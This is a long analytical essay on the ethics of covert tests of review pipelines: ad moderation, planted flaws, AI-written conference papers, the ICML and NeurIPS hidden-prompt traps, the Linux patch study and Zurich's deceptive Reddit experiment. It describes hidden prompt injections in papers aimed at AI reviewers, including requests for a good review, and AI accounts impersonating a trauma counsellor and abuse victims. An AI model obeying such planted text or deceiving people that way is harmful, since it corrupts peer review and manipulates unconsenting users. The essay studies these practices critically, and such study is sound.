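Before the Irish general election of 2024, Global Witness sent TikTok 28 ads containing disinformation, half in Irish and half in English. TikTok approved 11, and Global Witness deleted them all before publication, as The Journal's *TikTok approved 'obvious' election-related disinformation ads, including in Irish language* (2024) reported. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes the same method. Amnesty scheduled its ads for a future date to leave time to cancel them, and Facebook approved eight. Meta,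 which owns Facebook, had not replied to Amnesty's questions when the findings came out.

These tests created almost none of the dangers of the ClawHub skills. No member of the public saw the ads, so the tests collected nothing from anyone and left nothing to recall. Global Witness can also repeat them cheaply. In Brazil in 2022, Facebook approved all of the group's disinformation ads. After Global Witness reported the problem and tried again, Facebook still approved between 20% and 50%, according to the *Summary of findings* by Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group that worked with Global Witness on a similar test in the United States. In a British test in 2024, by contrast, TikTok and YouTube rejected every ad or suspended the group's accounts.

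The method does burden the platforms' staff. After a test in South Africa, TikTok told Global Witness that its software had correctly flagged the ads but that a human moderator had overruled it. That information is useful, but a person also spent time on fake hate speech and made a mistake that the company then described in public.

The platforms' main objection is that withdrawing an ad before it runs tests only the first check. Meta said in reply to the South African test that it can review ads again once they are live. Fortune (2024) reported in October that TikTok had approved four of eight ads with false claims about the American election. TikTok answered that the four had passed only the first stage of moderation and had never run. Global Witness can't disprove this without letting the ads run, which would show voters false claims about an election.

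This limit is real but matters less than the platforms suggest. A review after an ad goes live comes too late for the people who have already seen it. The platforms also have records of how many bad ads their later checks catch, and how soon, and could publish those figures.

Other testers could also have stopped earlier. The Amazon Q hacker could have reported the problem as soon as they had the credentials, four days before the release. Osmanovic Thunström's case is harder because she wanted to know what commercial chatbots would do with material from the open web. She could have trained a small model of her own on the fake papers, but she would have learned nothing about the filters used by Microsoft or Google. If an experiment has to reach the public to answer its question, the tester should at least choose a subject in which mistakes do little harm. Her imaginary eyelid complaint was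 a much better choice than an imaginary cancer drug.

### The risk from forty plants

A small risk grows when a tester takes it many times. Suppose that a tester sends Tarn, the invented software company, 40 planted pull requests over a year. Each has a 1% chance of escaping to the clinics before the tester removes it. The chance that any one of them stays inside Tarn is 0.99, and the chance that all 40 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.67. So the chance of at least one escape is

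1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. To bring the total down to 1%, the tester would have to cut the risk for each plant to about 1 in 4,000.

The tester could plant fewer flaws instead. With 20, the chance of an escape falls to about 18%. But planting fewer flaws gives a less reliable estimate of how often reviewers miss them.

The formula assumes that escapes are independent. If the tester uses a single script to withdraw everything and the script fails, all 40 may escape together. Relying on one script makes the chance of at least one escape lower than one in three, but the outcome much worse if it happens.

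The 1% figure is hypothetical, and real testers will rarely know their own. Even if 40 planted exploits in a row stay contained, the true risk of escape could be as high as about 7% per exploit. At that rate, a tester would have roughly a one in twenty chance of seeing no escapes in 40 tries.

Some safeguards lower the 1%, while others only limit the damage after an escape.

| Safeguard | Lowers the 1%? | How it works |
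|---|---|---|
| A block on release | Yes | The control team stops planted items from leaving, whatever the reviewers decide. |
| A copy of the pipeline | Yes | Approved items have no route to real users. |
| A delayed publication date | Yes | The tester has time to cancel, as Amnesty did. |
| No dangerous instruction | No | An escaped item has nothing harmful to carry out, even if someone repairs it. |
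| No personal data | No | The tester holds nothing that could identify the people affected. |
| A notice on screen | No | People learn at once that they have run a test, and whom to contact. |
| Published fingerprints | No | Others can find copies by comparing files with a code unique to each planted item. Amazon published one for version 1.84.0. |

Disabling a planted exploit is one of the safeguards that make an escape less serious without lowering the 1% chance that it happens. It may even raise that chance if the tester feels safe enough to leave the exploit in place for longer.

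A block on release is probably the most useful of these, but an outsider can't stop a company from shipping its own code, so it requires help from inside, which the Minnesota researchers didn't have.

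## What do the hidden tests of peer review show about consent?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and conference organisers ran several covert tests of scientific peer review. One company had permission from almost everyone involved, others had none, and the organisers tested their own reviewers.

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. A few reviewers score each paper, usually without knowing who wrote it. An area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision to the program chairs, who run the conference. Workshops attached to the conference have their own organisers and are easier to get into.

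Most reviewers are unpaid, and they have a lot to read. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, about four each. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers that year, almost four times as many as in 2023. ICML requires some authors to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered, and calls them reciprocal reviewers.

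Some authors have AI systems write their papers, and some reviewers have them write their reviews. Companies therefore want to know whether reviewers will accept AI-written papers, and organisers want to know whether reviewers still review papers themselves.

### Three papers sent with permission

The Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners built The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 they sent three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning. They first got permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-written, but not which ones.

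One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the passing paper, as everyone had agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-written papers should appear alongside human ones.

The reviewers gave something close to standing consent. They knew about the test in general terms, and anyone who disliked the idea could presumably have stepped down. The warning also revealed very little. If the organisers assigned papers at random, a reviewer with three papers had about a one in five chance of getting at least one by the AI system.

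Asking permission also limited the burden. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overloading reviewers.

Permission weakened the test in one respect. The organisers would normally have made the final decision on each paper, but they skipped that step because they knew about the experiment. They told the researchers that the paper would very probably have been accepted, though Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could still have rejected it. A larger conference could avoid this problem by leaving one senior decision-maker out of the control team.

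The result was modest anyway, because the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions and the team had picked its three most promising papers. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, said that a mediocre graduate student could be expected to do as well. But deceiving more people would not have fixed these weaknesses, which come from the small sample and the easy venue.

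### Papers sent without asking

Autoscience, another startup, sent four papers by its AI system, Carl, to the same year's ICLR workshops. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that three were accepted and that the reviewers did not know Carl was an AI system. A third company, Intology, also had work by its system, Zochi, accepted at the workshops. Neither Autoscience nor Intology had asked the organisers first. Academics complained that the companies were using reviewers as unpaid product testers, and that nobody had agreed to this.

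The companies could reply that a paper is not a planted flaw, and that reviewers signed up to review sound research, whoever or whatever wrote it. Disclosure might also bias reviewers, a worry that Sakana AI shares. This would be a good reply if the companies had only wanted to publish research, but they also used the acceptances to promote their systems. When a later Zochi paper got into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, Intology announced "a groundbreaking milestone". Reviewers write comments partly to help other researchers improve, and they might have spent their time differently had they known they were helping a company with its publicity.

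Reviewers' time is also much scarcer than AI-written papers. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's creators, told Scientific American that his system could produce a paper in 15 hours for about $140. If twenty companies each sent twenty papers with no duty to ask the organisers first, reviewers would have 400 more papers to read, and the organisers would have no chance to set a limit.

It's hard to argue that the companies needed secrecy, because Sakana AI was studying much the same question at the same conference with everyone's permission. Secrecy didn't produce better evidence either. Sakana AI says in a footnote that people wrote one section of a rival's papers, apparently Carl's, and polished the language. It adds that the reviewers recommended rejection on average, but that the track, which was designed to be inclusive, accepted the papers anyway. As a competitor, Sakana AI has reasons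 to play down the result, though it also linked to the reviews so that readers could check. For the ACL paper, people verified Zochi's results before submission and corresponded with the reviewers, according to Scientific American.

ICLR has since made the rules clearer. Yanan Sui, who chaired its workshops in 2026, told the magazine that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must say how they used AI. A company that secretly repeated the experiment there would now break a rule as well as take people's time.

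### Hidden text at ICML

ICML's organisers were testing their own pipeline, so authorisation was not in doubt. For 2026 they offered reviewers two policies. One banned AI altogether, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy.

The organisers then added hidden text to every paper, telling any AI system that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the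 hidden text and mentioned it.

The organisers found that 506 people who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from reviewing because they had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers because the 398 reciprocal reviewers for those papers had broken the ban.

This was a small part of the total AI use. The 506 people were about 5% of the reviewers under the ban. In a later anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, and the survey excluded those ICML had already caught. Keen reviewers were overrepresented among the respondents, so the true figure is uncertain, but it is probably well above 5%. The organisers acknowledged that they were likely to catch only the most careless users, who gave the whole file to an AI system and pasted in its output.

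The hidden text also affected reviewers who had never agreed to the ban. It flagged nearly 1,000 of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, or about 2.9%. ICML took no action, since some of these reviewers may only have been polishing their writing, which the policy allowed. But the organisers had interfered with a tool they had told these reviewers they could use, and some authors presumably received reviews containing two odd phrases.

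### Whose hidden text is it?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) ran a similar hidden test in 2026. Its main rule was narrower than ICML's ban. Reviewers could consult chatbots for background but could not upload the papers, which are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes what happened when some reviewers found the hidden text.

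Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts papers into Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When he found instructions to an AI system in the first paper, he assumed that its authors were cheating and rejected it. He reversed the rejection only after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it on Reddit. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the text in all four of her papers, and then in the conference's copy of a paper of her own.

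NeurIPS said it was replying to every reviewer who noticed the text and telling them not to penalise the papers. But a reviewer who marks a paper down without getting in touch won't receive that reply, and the authors may never learn why their score was low. When The Transmitter published its article, shortly before ICML met in July, Auer thought this might be happening to other papers. The article gives no count of the authors affected or the reviewers caught.

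Auer's mistake was reasonable, because authors do hide such text. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, had found a preprint containing a concealed instruction to give it a "balanced but ultimately good review". By then, a biomechanics journal had retracted an article over a similar prompt, and the article's authors confirmed they had inserted it, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

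Some authors whose prompts came to light have said that they were setting traps for lazy reviewers. The claim isn't absurd, given that ICML and NeurIPS set traps of just this kind. But there are a few ways to check it:

- *What the text asks for.* A trap only needs to leave a mark, such as an unusual phrase. A request for a good review also helps the author, which a trap has no need to do.
- *What the author wrote down beforehand.* Before submitting, an honest tester could leave a dated description of the trap with a university ethics office or a journal editor who isn't handling the paper.
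- *What the author did afterwards.* Someone trying to expose lazy reviewers would report a suspicious review when it arrived. An author who received glowing praise and kept quiet until somebody found the prompt is much harder to believe.

Brown found that the journal version of the preprint no longer contained the text. This is weaker evidence of the author's intent, because a cheat and a tester would both have reason to remove the text once the reviews were in.

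Even a sincere author would be testing someone else's pipeline and would have a personal stake in the outcome. Telling the editor first would address both the doubt about the author's motive and the lack of authorisation.

The organisers' own traps make this kind of cheating harder to police. If reviewers learn to ignore hidden text because it probably came from the conference, they will ignore the authors' hidden text too. The organisers can tell the two apart by checking the file the authors originally submitted, but reviewers can't. Before they start reading, reviewers need to be told where to ask.

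| Test | Who knew | Who agreed to what | Who bore the cost | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | The organisers knew everything. Reviewers knew that some papers were AI-written. | The organisers authorised it and an ethics board approved it. Reviewers had a general warning. | The reviewers of three papers | One paper in three scored well enough for an easy workshop. |
| Autoscience and Intology | The companies | Neither the organisers nor the reviewers agreed to a test. | Reviewers, who thought that they were helping a researcher | With some human help, AI-written papers could get in. |
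| ICML | The organisers, and later anyone who had heard about the hidden text | Reviewers under the ban agreed not to use AI. | Rule-breakers, their co-authors, area chairs, and authors who lost reviews | At least 506 reviewers broke the ban. |
| NeurIPS | The organisers, and reviewers who found the text | Reviewers had a rule against uploading papers. | Reviewers who found the text, and any authors they wrongly blamed | Reviewers can mistake the organisers' text for the authors'. |
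| Authors' hidden prompts | The authors | Nobody else agreed to anything. | Competing authors, and journals that had to retract | Very little, unless the author reports what happened. |

### Does agreeing to a rule mean agreeing to a trap?

ICML told reviewers on its policy page that they might be barred from using AI, that their own papers could be rejected if they broke the rule, and that the chairs might assign some policies at random as part of a study. The page didn't mention hidden text. So reviewers had agreed to a rule and had fair warning of the penalty, but they hadn't agreed to this way of catching violations.

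The organisers' defence relies heavily on the agreement, and they stressed that they had acted only against people who had explicitly accepted the ban. They wrote that enforcing it protected "our trust in each other". Auer also appealed to trust, but thought that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship on which reviewing depends. Atito objected that conferences blame reviewers too readily for the problems of peer review, because reviewers are its most visible part.

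A promise not to use AI seems to give organisers some right to check. Researchers had insisted on reviewers who would not use AI for 29% of ICML's main-track papers, and that assurance would have meant little to them if nobody ever checked. But a right to check doesn't justify every method. Searching reviewers' laptops would also have worked, but reviewers didn't agree to that by accepting the ban.

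ICML's method is defensible because it was fairly unintrusive. The organisers only examined reviews, which people had written for them to read. The hidden text didn't tempt anyone to use AI, and a reviewer who kept the promise not to use it would usually never notice the text. The Minnesota patches, by contrast, made work for every maintainer who took them seriously. If the ICML method is acceptable, it's because it burdened honest reviewers so little, and claiming that they had secretly consented to it adds nothing to the justification.

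That argument doesn't apply to the reviewers under the permissive policy, who followed the rules if they only polished their reviews. It is also weaker at NeurIPS, where honest reviewers like Auer lost time and nearly harmed innocent authors.

Both conferences could have met much of Auer's objection by announcing in advance that they might plant text in papers to detect AI use. Reviewers would then have given standing consent, and those who stumbled on the text would have known to suspect the organisers. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that discussing its prompts in detail would make them less effective, but it could have announced that a check existed without describing it. ICML's method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people. With a direct notice, ICML would probably have caught fewer, because some reviewers would have obeyed the rule and others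 would have hidden their AI use better. Organisers who want reviewers to keep their promise should welcome more of them obeying the rule, and reviewers intent on hiding their AI use could already have learned about the method from the news.

### May a test lead to punishment?

ICML checked whether people had kept a promise, whereas most of the tests in the previous sections checked how well people spotted problems. Punishment is much easier to justify for a broken promise than for a mistake. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. Punishing the reviewers who missed it would have been unfair and pointless, because when nearly everyone misses something, the fault probably lies in how the work is set up, and the remedy is to change the setup.

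Reviewers under the ban knew the rule, had a choice about accepting it, and faced almost no risk of a false accusation. Those are good conditions for a penalty, but the one ICML chose was less fair. It rejected whole papers, which usually have several authors, because of what one person had done. Some people were the reciprocal reviewer for more than one paper, so one person's offence could lead ICML to reject the work of two groups of colleagues. Another 108 people committed the same offence but lost only their reviews, because they weren't reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration.

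ICML could answer that a reciprocal reviewer works on behalf of the paper, so all its authors benefit, and that deleting a review would do little to deter someone who hadn't wanted to write it. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support". Still, a ban on submitting papers the following year would have punished the reviewer responsible. Some survey respondents suggested bans lasting several years.

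The penalties also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Area chairs had to find replacement reviewers, and some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so other people's work was wasted. One area chair, leimao, had a rejected paper in his batch and complained in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that area chairs didn't know which policy each paper was under.

It is unclear how much damage the banned AI use did. Kim and colleagues compared papers that ICML had randomly assigned to the two policies and found almost no difference in scores or acceptance rates. Many reviewers ignored their policy, so this doesn't prove that AI use is harmless. Even if it is, authors who had asked for human reviewers were entitled to them. But the finding makes it harder to argue that ICML had to reject 497 papers to protect the quality of its decisions.

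Anyone who wants to learn how reviewers use AI, rather than enforce a rule, has better methods than a hidden test. NeurIPS also ran an announced experiment in 2026, which gave participating reviewers an AI tool for some of their papers but not others. In the ICML survey, which promised anonymity, 165 of the 732 respondents under the ban admitted to breaking it. Few would have admitted it under their own names while the conference could still reject their papers.

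## How have ethics boards judged such studies?

An ethics board could have prevented much of the trouble over the Linux patches, but the researchers did not consult theirs until after the experiment. A University of Zurich committee reviewed the plan for a covert experiment on Reddit beforehand and advised changes, but the researchers still broke the site's rules. Knowing what a board decides, and in what order, helps explain what went wrong in each case.

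### Four questions

An American board that receives a plan for a covert test has to settle four questions:

1. Is it research?
2. Does it involve human subjects?
3. Is it exempt?
4. If it isn't exempt, may the researchers go ahead without informed consent?

If the answer to either of the first two is no, the board has no say and the other questions don't arise.

Most university studies of code review or peer review are research under the Common Rule, because the researchers hope to learn something that applies beyond the people they tested. The text published by HHS lists some activities that don't count as research, including authorised operations in support of national security, so a defence agency that secretly tested its own monitoring staff would probably not need a board's approval.

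A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses or analyses it, or about whom a researcher obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Interaction includes communication, and intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, so emailing somebody a planted flaw looks like both. But the definition covers only people "about whom" information is obtained, and a researcher can claim that the information is about something other than the person who supplied it.

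Some studies of people are exempt from most of the rules. Observing public behaviour is usually exempt, but a tester who plants something is doing more than observing. The exemption closest to covert testing is for "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who have agreed in advance. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. If the study involves deception, participants must first be told that they will be unaware of its nature or purpose, or misled about it, and must agree to that.

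Suppose a university researcher recruits engineers at Tarn, the invented software company, and warns them that she will mislead them about what she is studying. This meets the condition on deception, but her study might still not be exempt, because an engineer who approves a planted flaw may well be embarrassed, and a year-long test is not brief.

For studies that aren't exempt, researchers need informed consent unless the board waives it. To do that, the board must find and document that:

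- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects, meaning no more than they would ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do without the identifying details;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the researchers will give subjects further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

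These conditions protect only the people studied. Linux users were not subjects of the Minnesota study on any reading, so the risk that a flawed patch would reach them does not count against a waiver. Under the general criteria for approval, boards also weigh only risks to subjects, and they should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. That arguably excludes one of the main worries about publishing an exploit, that attackers will copy it. Boards do have to arrange for researchers to report unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, but those reports come only after a problem has occurred.

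### The Menlo Report

Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) wrote *The Menlo Report* to close this gap for computer research. They kept the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 document on which the Common Rule is based, and added a fourth on law and the public interest. The last column applies each principle to covert tests.

| Principle | What it requires of researchers | What it would mean for a planted flaw |
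|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Obtain informed consent, and respect people whom the research affects without targeting them. | Get reviewers' consent or justify doing without it, and consider users too. |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh probable harms against probable benefits. | Keep the flaw away from users, and have a plan in case it escapes. |
| Justice | Choose subjects fairly and share out the burdens. | Don't pick volunteers just because their mailing list is open to anyone. |
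| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and answer for what you do. | Tell people afterwards which items were fake, and who sent them. |

Their most useful suggestion is that research reviewers ask whether a project could harm people, whether or not they are "subjects". A flawed patch to the kernel would clearly need scrutiny under this test.

The report allows for deception but says that a board may require a debriefing to repair the loss of trust. It also describes an argument for skipping the debriefing: people in a phishing study, for example, might suffer more from learning that researchers had deceived them than from real attackers. That argument is much weaker for planted code or papers, because somebody has to know which items are fake to remove them.

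*The Menlo Report* has no legal force, and its standing is now rather uncertain. The US Department of Homeland Security, which funded it, has marked it as archived without a replacement, as Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*. Security conferences still refer authors to it.

### Minnesota's ruling on the Linux study

The Minnesota researchers sent the last of the study's patches on 21 August 2020, as Lu later confirmed to the kernel developers. After the complaints in November, they submitted a form to their ethics board to determine whether the work was human-subjects research. The board decided that it was not, and that the board therefore had no jurisdiction.

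IEEE S&P's statement reports the ruling but not the board's reasons. The researchers' own descriptions of the experiment suggest one. In their open letter, Lu and his co-authors wrote that their goal was to "identify issues with the patching process". Linderud and Torres-Arias quoted an earlier Twitter message in which one of the paper's authors called the experiment "a regular bug-patching process", except that it split a bug fix into two steps. If a study is about a process, its authors can say that they gathered no information about any living individual. The people they wrote to then don't meet the definition of a human subject.

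It is hard to accept that the Linux study examined a process rather than people. The process consisted largely of people deciding whether a change made sense, and the researchers wrote to those people to see what they would decide. A finding that a reviewer missed the planted flaw is information about that reviewer. The researchers seemed to recognise this in April 2021, when they held back the patches because publishing them would reveal who had replied.

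Other universities might have ruled differently. Lehigh University's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions* classifies obtaining research data through intervention or interaction with an individual as human-subjects research, even when the data are neither private nor identifiable, so the Linux study would probably have counted there.

Taken literally, that test covers a great deal. In a comment thread on the news site LWN (which includes gus3, 2021, *The TAB report on the UMN affair*), a reader called epa objected that even an honest patch would become an experiment on humans if its author later mentioned it in a paper. A commenter who said he was one of the four people who signed the complaint to the conference replied that the Minnesota researchers had set out to deceive people, and that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm. The difference in purpose seems enough to answer epa,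 because someone who sends an honest patch wants the bug fixed and isn't collecting reviewers' reactions.

The conference's program committee could not agree on whether the developers were human subjects. It could still condemn the study because it had "no doubt" that the study had violated the autonomy of what *The Menlo Report* calls secondary stakeholders, people who can be harmed by research without being its direct subjects.

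It also found that the researchers had given their board too little detail about the experiment. The ruling may reflect how the form described the study more than what the Common Rule requires. A board member who read about a "patching process" and knew nothing of Linux might not have realised that each patch would go to a person for review.

The University of Minnesota's computer science department suspended this line of research on 21 April 2021. Its leaders promised in the *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) to investigate "the process by which this research method was approved". The university's ethics board had not approved the method, because it had decided that the research did not need its approval.

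### Could the board have waived consent?

If the board had treated the maintainers as human subjects, the study would not have been exempt, because the maintainers had not agreed to anything in advance. The board would have had to check the study against the five conditions for a waiver.

The researchers could fairly argue that their study posed minimal risk. Kernel maintainers deal with bad patches all the time, and a few more short ones added little to their work. The greater risk was to the maintainers' reputations, since anyone who had seen the patches could find their replies in a public archive.

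On practicability, the researchers argued that maintainers who knew about the study would look out for the patches. That is true of the experiment they chose, but a board should also have asked whether a different one would do, perhaps with developers who had agreed that researchers might mislead them. The condition on identifiable private information hardly applied, because behaviour is private only when people can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record it, and the developers were writing to a public list.

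The condition on rights and welfare is the most difficult. Deceiving people without their consent cannot be enough to violate it, or no board could ever waive consent for a deceptive study. Here the maintainers gave their time to improve the kernel, and the project's rules entitled them to know who was sending code. Lu and his co-authors later admitted that it was hurtful to waste the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission". A strict board would have refused a waiver for this reason, but a more lenient one might have accepted three small patches if a senior developer had known who was behind the false names.

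The study clearly failed the last condition. "Whenever appropriate" gives researchers some latitude, but not enough to justify the eight months the Minnesota group took to say which patches were fake.

The study should therefore not have received a waiver as the researchers ran it, though a revised version might have. Boards can require changes before they approve a project, and this one could have required a same-day debriefing if the researchers had asked in July 2020, but they asked too late. Even with a waiver, they would have needed the kernel project's authorisation.

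### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive AI could be, not to test the forum's moderators. But they had to deceive the moderators as well as the users, because the forum bans AI-written comments.

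Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a person who worked with trauma patients, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A separate AI system guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to make the replies more persuasive. The researchers' instructions to that system falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

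The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson said that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

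The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised. They argued that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said they had checked each comment by hand to make sure it was harmless.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. By their account, reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the ethics commission investigated and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university also replied that it had no power to stop publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the study yielded important insights and its risks were minimal.

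Moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in late April 2025. Within days Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. It also said the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

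The risks were probably not minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said that manipulating people in online communities through deception is not low-risk. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, took a similar view in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons. She thought the comments from a supposed trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category. She would have asked whether the risks were like those of daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge was worth the lack of consent. Participants should also have learned about the study as soon as possible and had a chance to withdraw their data.

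The researchers could also have studied at least part of the question without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had done this by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. That method can't show whether a stranger changes their mind in a live conversation. But it might have shown enough, and the committee had asked the researchers to justify their approach better.

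Besides the debriefing, Hurst would have required the researchers to get the moderators' authorisation first, just as someone who wants to study a school asks the school. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was "very happy" to help researchers who approached it beforehand. The team might still have refused this study, since it objected partly to the manipulation itself.

### Ethics review at security conferences

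To publish, researchers have to satisfy a conference as well as an ethics board. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading computer security conferences published in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers.

Of the 1,154 papers, 839 (73%) contained no discussion of ethics. This is less worrying than it sounds, because most of those papers offered things like proofs and system designs and reported no research on people. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics and 99 mentioned review by a board, but only 64 mentioned informed consent. Some authors may think that naming the board is enough. Only 36 of the 1,154 papers cited *The Menlo Report* by name. These figures cover only what authors chose to write down, and they leave out any study that a conference rejected as unethical.

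In the interviews, researchers tended to define ethics as a balance of harm and benefit. One thought it might even be unethical "to not do a little harm" when a lot of good would come of it. Many people who run covert tests would probably agree, but good results alone don't qualify a study for a waiver under the Common Rule, which has a separate condition on the subjects' rights.

In 2024, none of the four conferences required every paper to discuss ethics, though all of them could reject unethical work. USENIX Security made the discussion compulsory for 2025, issued its own guidelines and gave authors extra space for it. Among other changes after the Linux affair, IEEE S&P added a box to the submission form for authors to declare research on human subjects, and another to the review form for reviewers to flag ethical concerns. If a reviewer ticks that box, the paper goes to the ethics committee,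 even if a university board has approved the research. A reviewer's brief remark about the ethics of the Linux paper led to no action in 2020, but would now be harder to overlook.

Conferences, however, review studies very late. The chairs of NAACL 2021, a conference on language processing, wrote in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that ethics review was valuable but hard to do well. They thought most of it should happen while researchers are designing a study, since a program committee sees only the completed work. Rejecting a paper doesn't give the reviewers back their time. It may deter the next group of researchers, but only if they need to publish at a conference.

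### Companies and independent researchers

The Common Rule applies only to research with a federal connection, though American universities generally require board review of research on people even without federal money. A company that pays for its own research usually does not have to seek review. Unless a federal agency was involved, the Common Rule did not require board review of Silverfort's plan for the ClawHub skill or Intology's plan to submit AI-written papers.

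Some companies get a review through a partner, as Sakana AI did through the University of British Columbia. Independent researchers can sometimes join an organisation that offers one. According to the Ronin Institute's *Human Subjects Research policy*, some of its scholars, who work outside universities, need a board's approval to publish or get funding. But in nine of the papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues read, the authors said they had wanted a board's approval and had no board to ask. Outside the United States, some universities have no suitable board, and others leave the decision to the researcher.

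For everyone else, review depends on whom the tester chooses to ask. A company might consult its lawyers, who will mostly consider the company's own risks. It might ask the pipeline owner, who can refuse. If it publishes its results in a blog post, nobody outside the company has to review the ethics beforehand.

The signatory who commented on LWN defended the higher standard for universities because the public pays for them. That is a reason to be strict with universities, but not to be lax with companies. A fake patch wastes the same amount of a maintainer's time whether it comes from a professor or a startup, and a startup may also be using the maintainer to advertise a product. *The Menlo Report* also addresses corporate and independent researchers, but it relies on them to regulate themselves.

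### Unclear rules, missing expertise or too little power?

Minnesota's ruling is some evidence that the federal definition is unclear. The board decided that the definition excluded the Linux study, while another university's board would probably have included it, and the security researchers on the program committee couldn't agree either. However, the study's researchers had described their experiment so poorly that it's hard to tell whether the Minnesota board misread the definition or never learned the facts.

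Most of the people who complain that boards lack expertise are computer researchers. *The Menlo Report* warned in 2012 that boards with little technical knowledge might wrongly treat risky computer research as exempt. IEEE S&P's chairs wrote that some of the field's usual problems, such as how to disclose a vulnerability, may be "completely unfamiliar" to boards. A lack of expertise is plausible and may explain Minnesota's ruling, but the Zurich committee recognised the main problems without apparent difficulty.

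Hurst admitted that if she had been on the committee, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or a victim of abuse. A board can't read a model's comments before they are written, but it can set limits on them, such as a ban on invented personal histories. The Zurich researchers could easily have obeyed such a ban, since they say they read every comment before posting it.

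Zurich is the clearest evidence that boards lack power, since the committee gave the right advice but could not enforce it. American boards have far more formal power. They can refuse a study or suspend one that breaks their conditions, and university officials may not approve covered research that a board has not approved. Minnesota's board used none of these powers because the researchers approached it late and it then ruled that it had no jurisdiction. A binding veto would have helped in Zurich, but it would have made no difference in Minnesota unless the researchers had consulted the board before starting.

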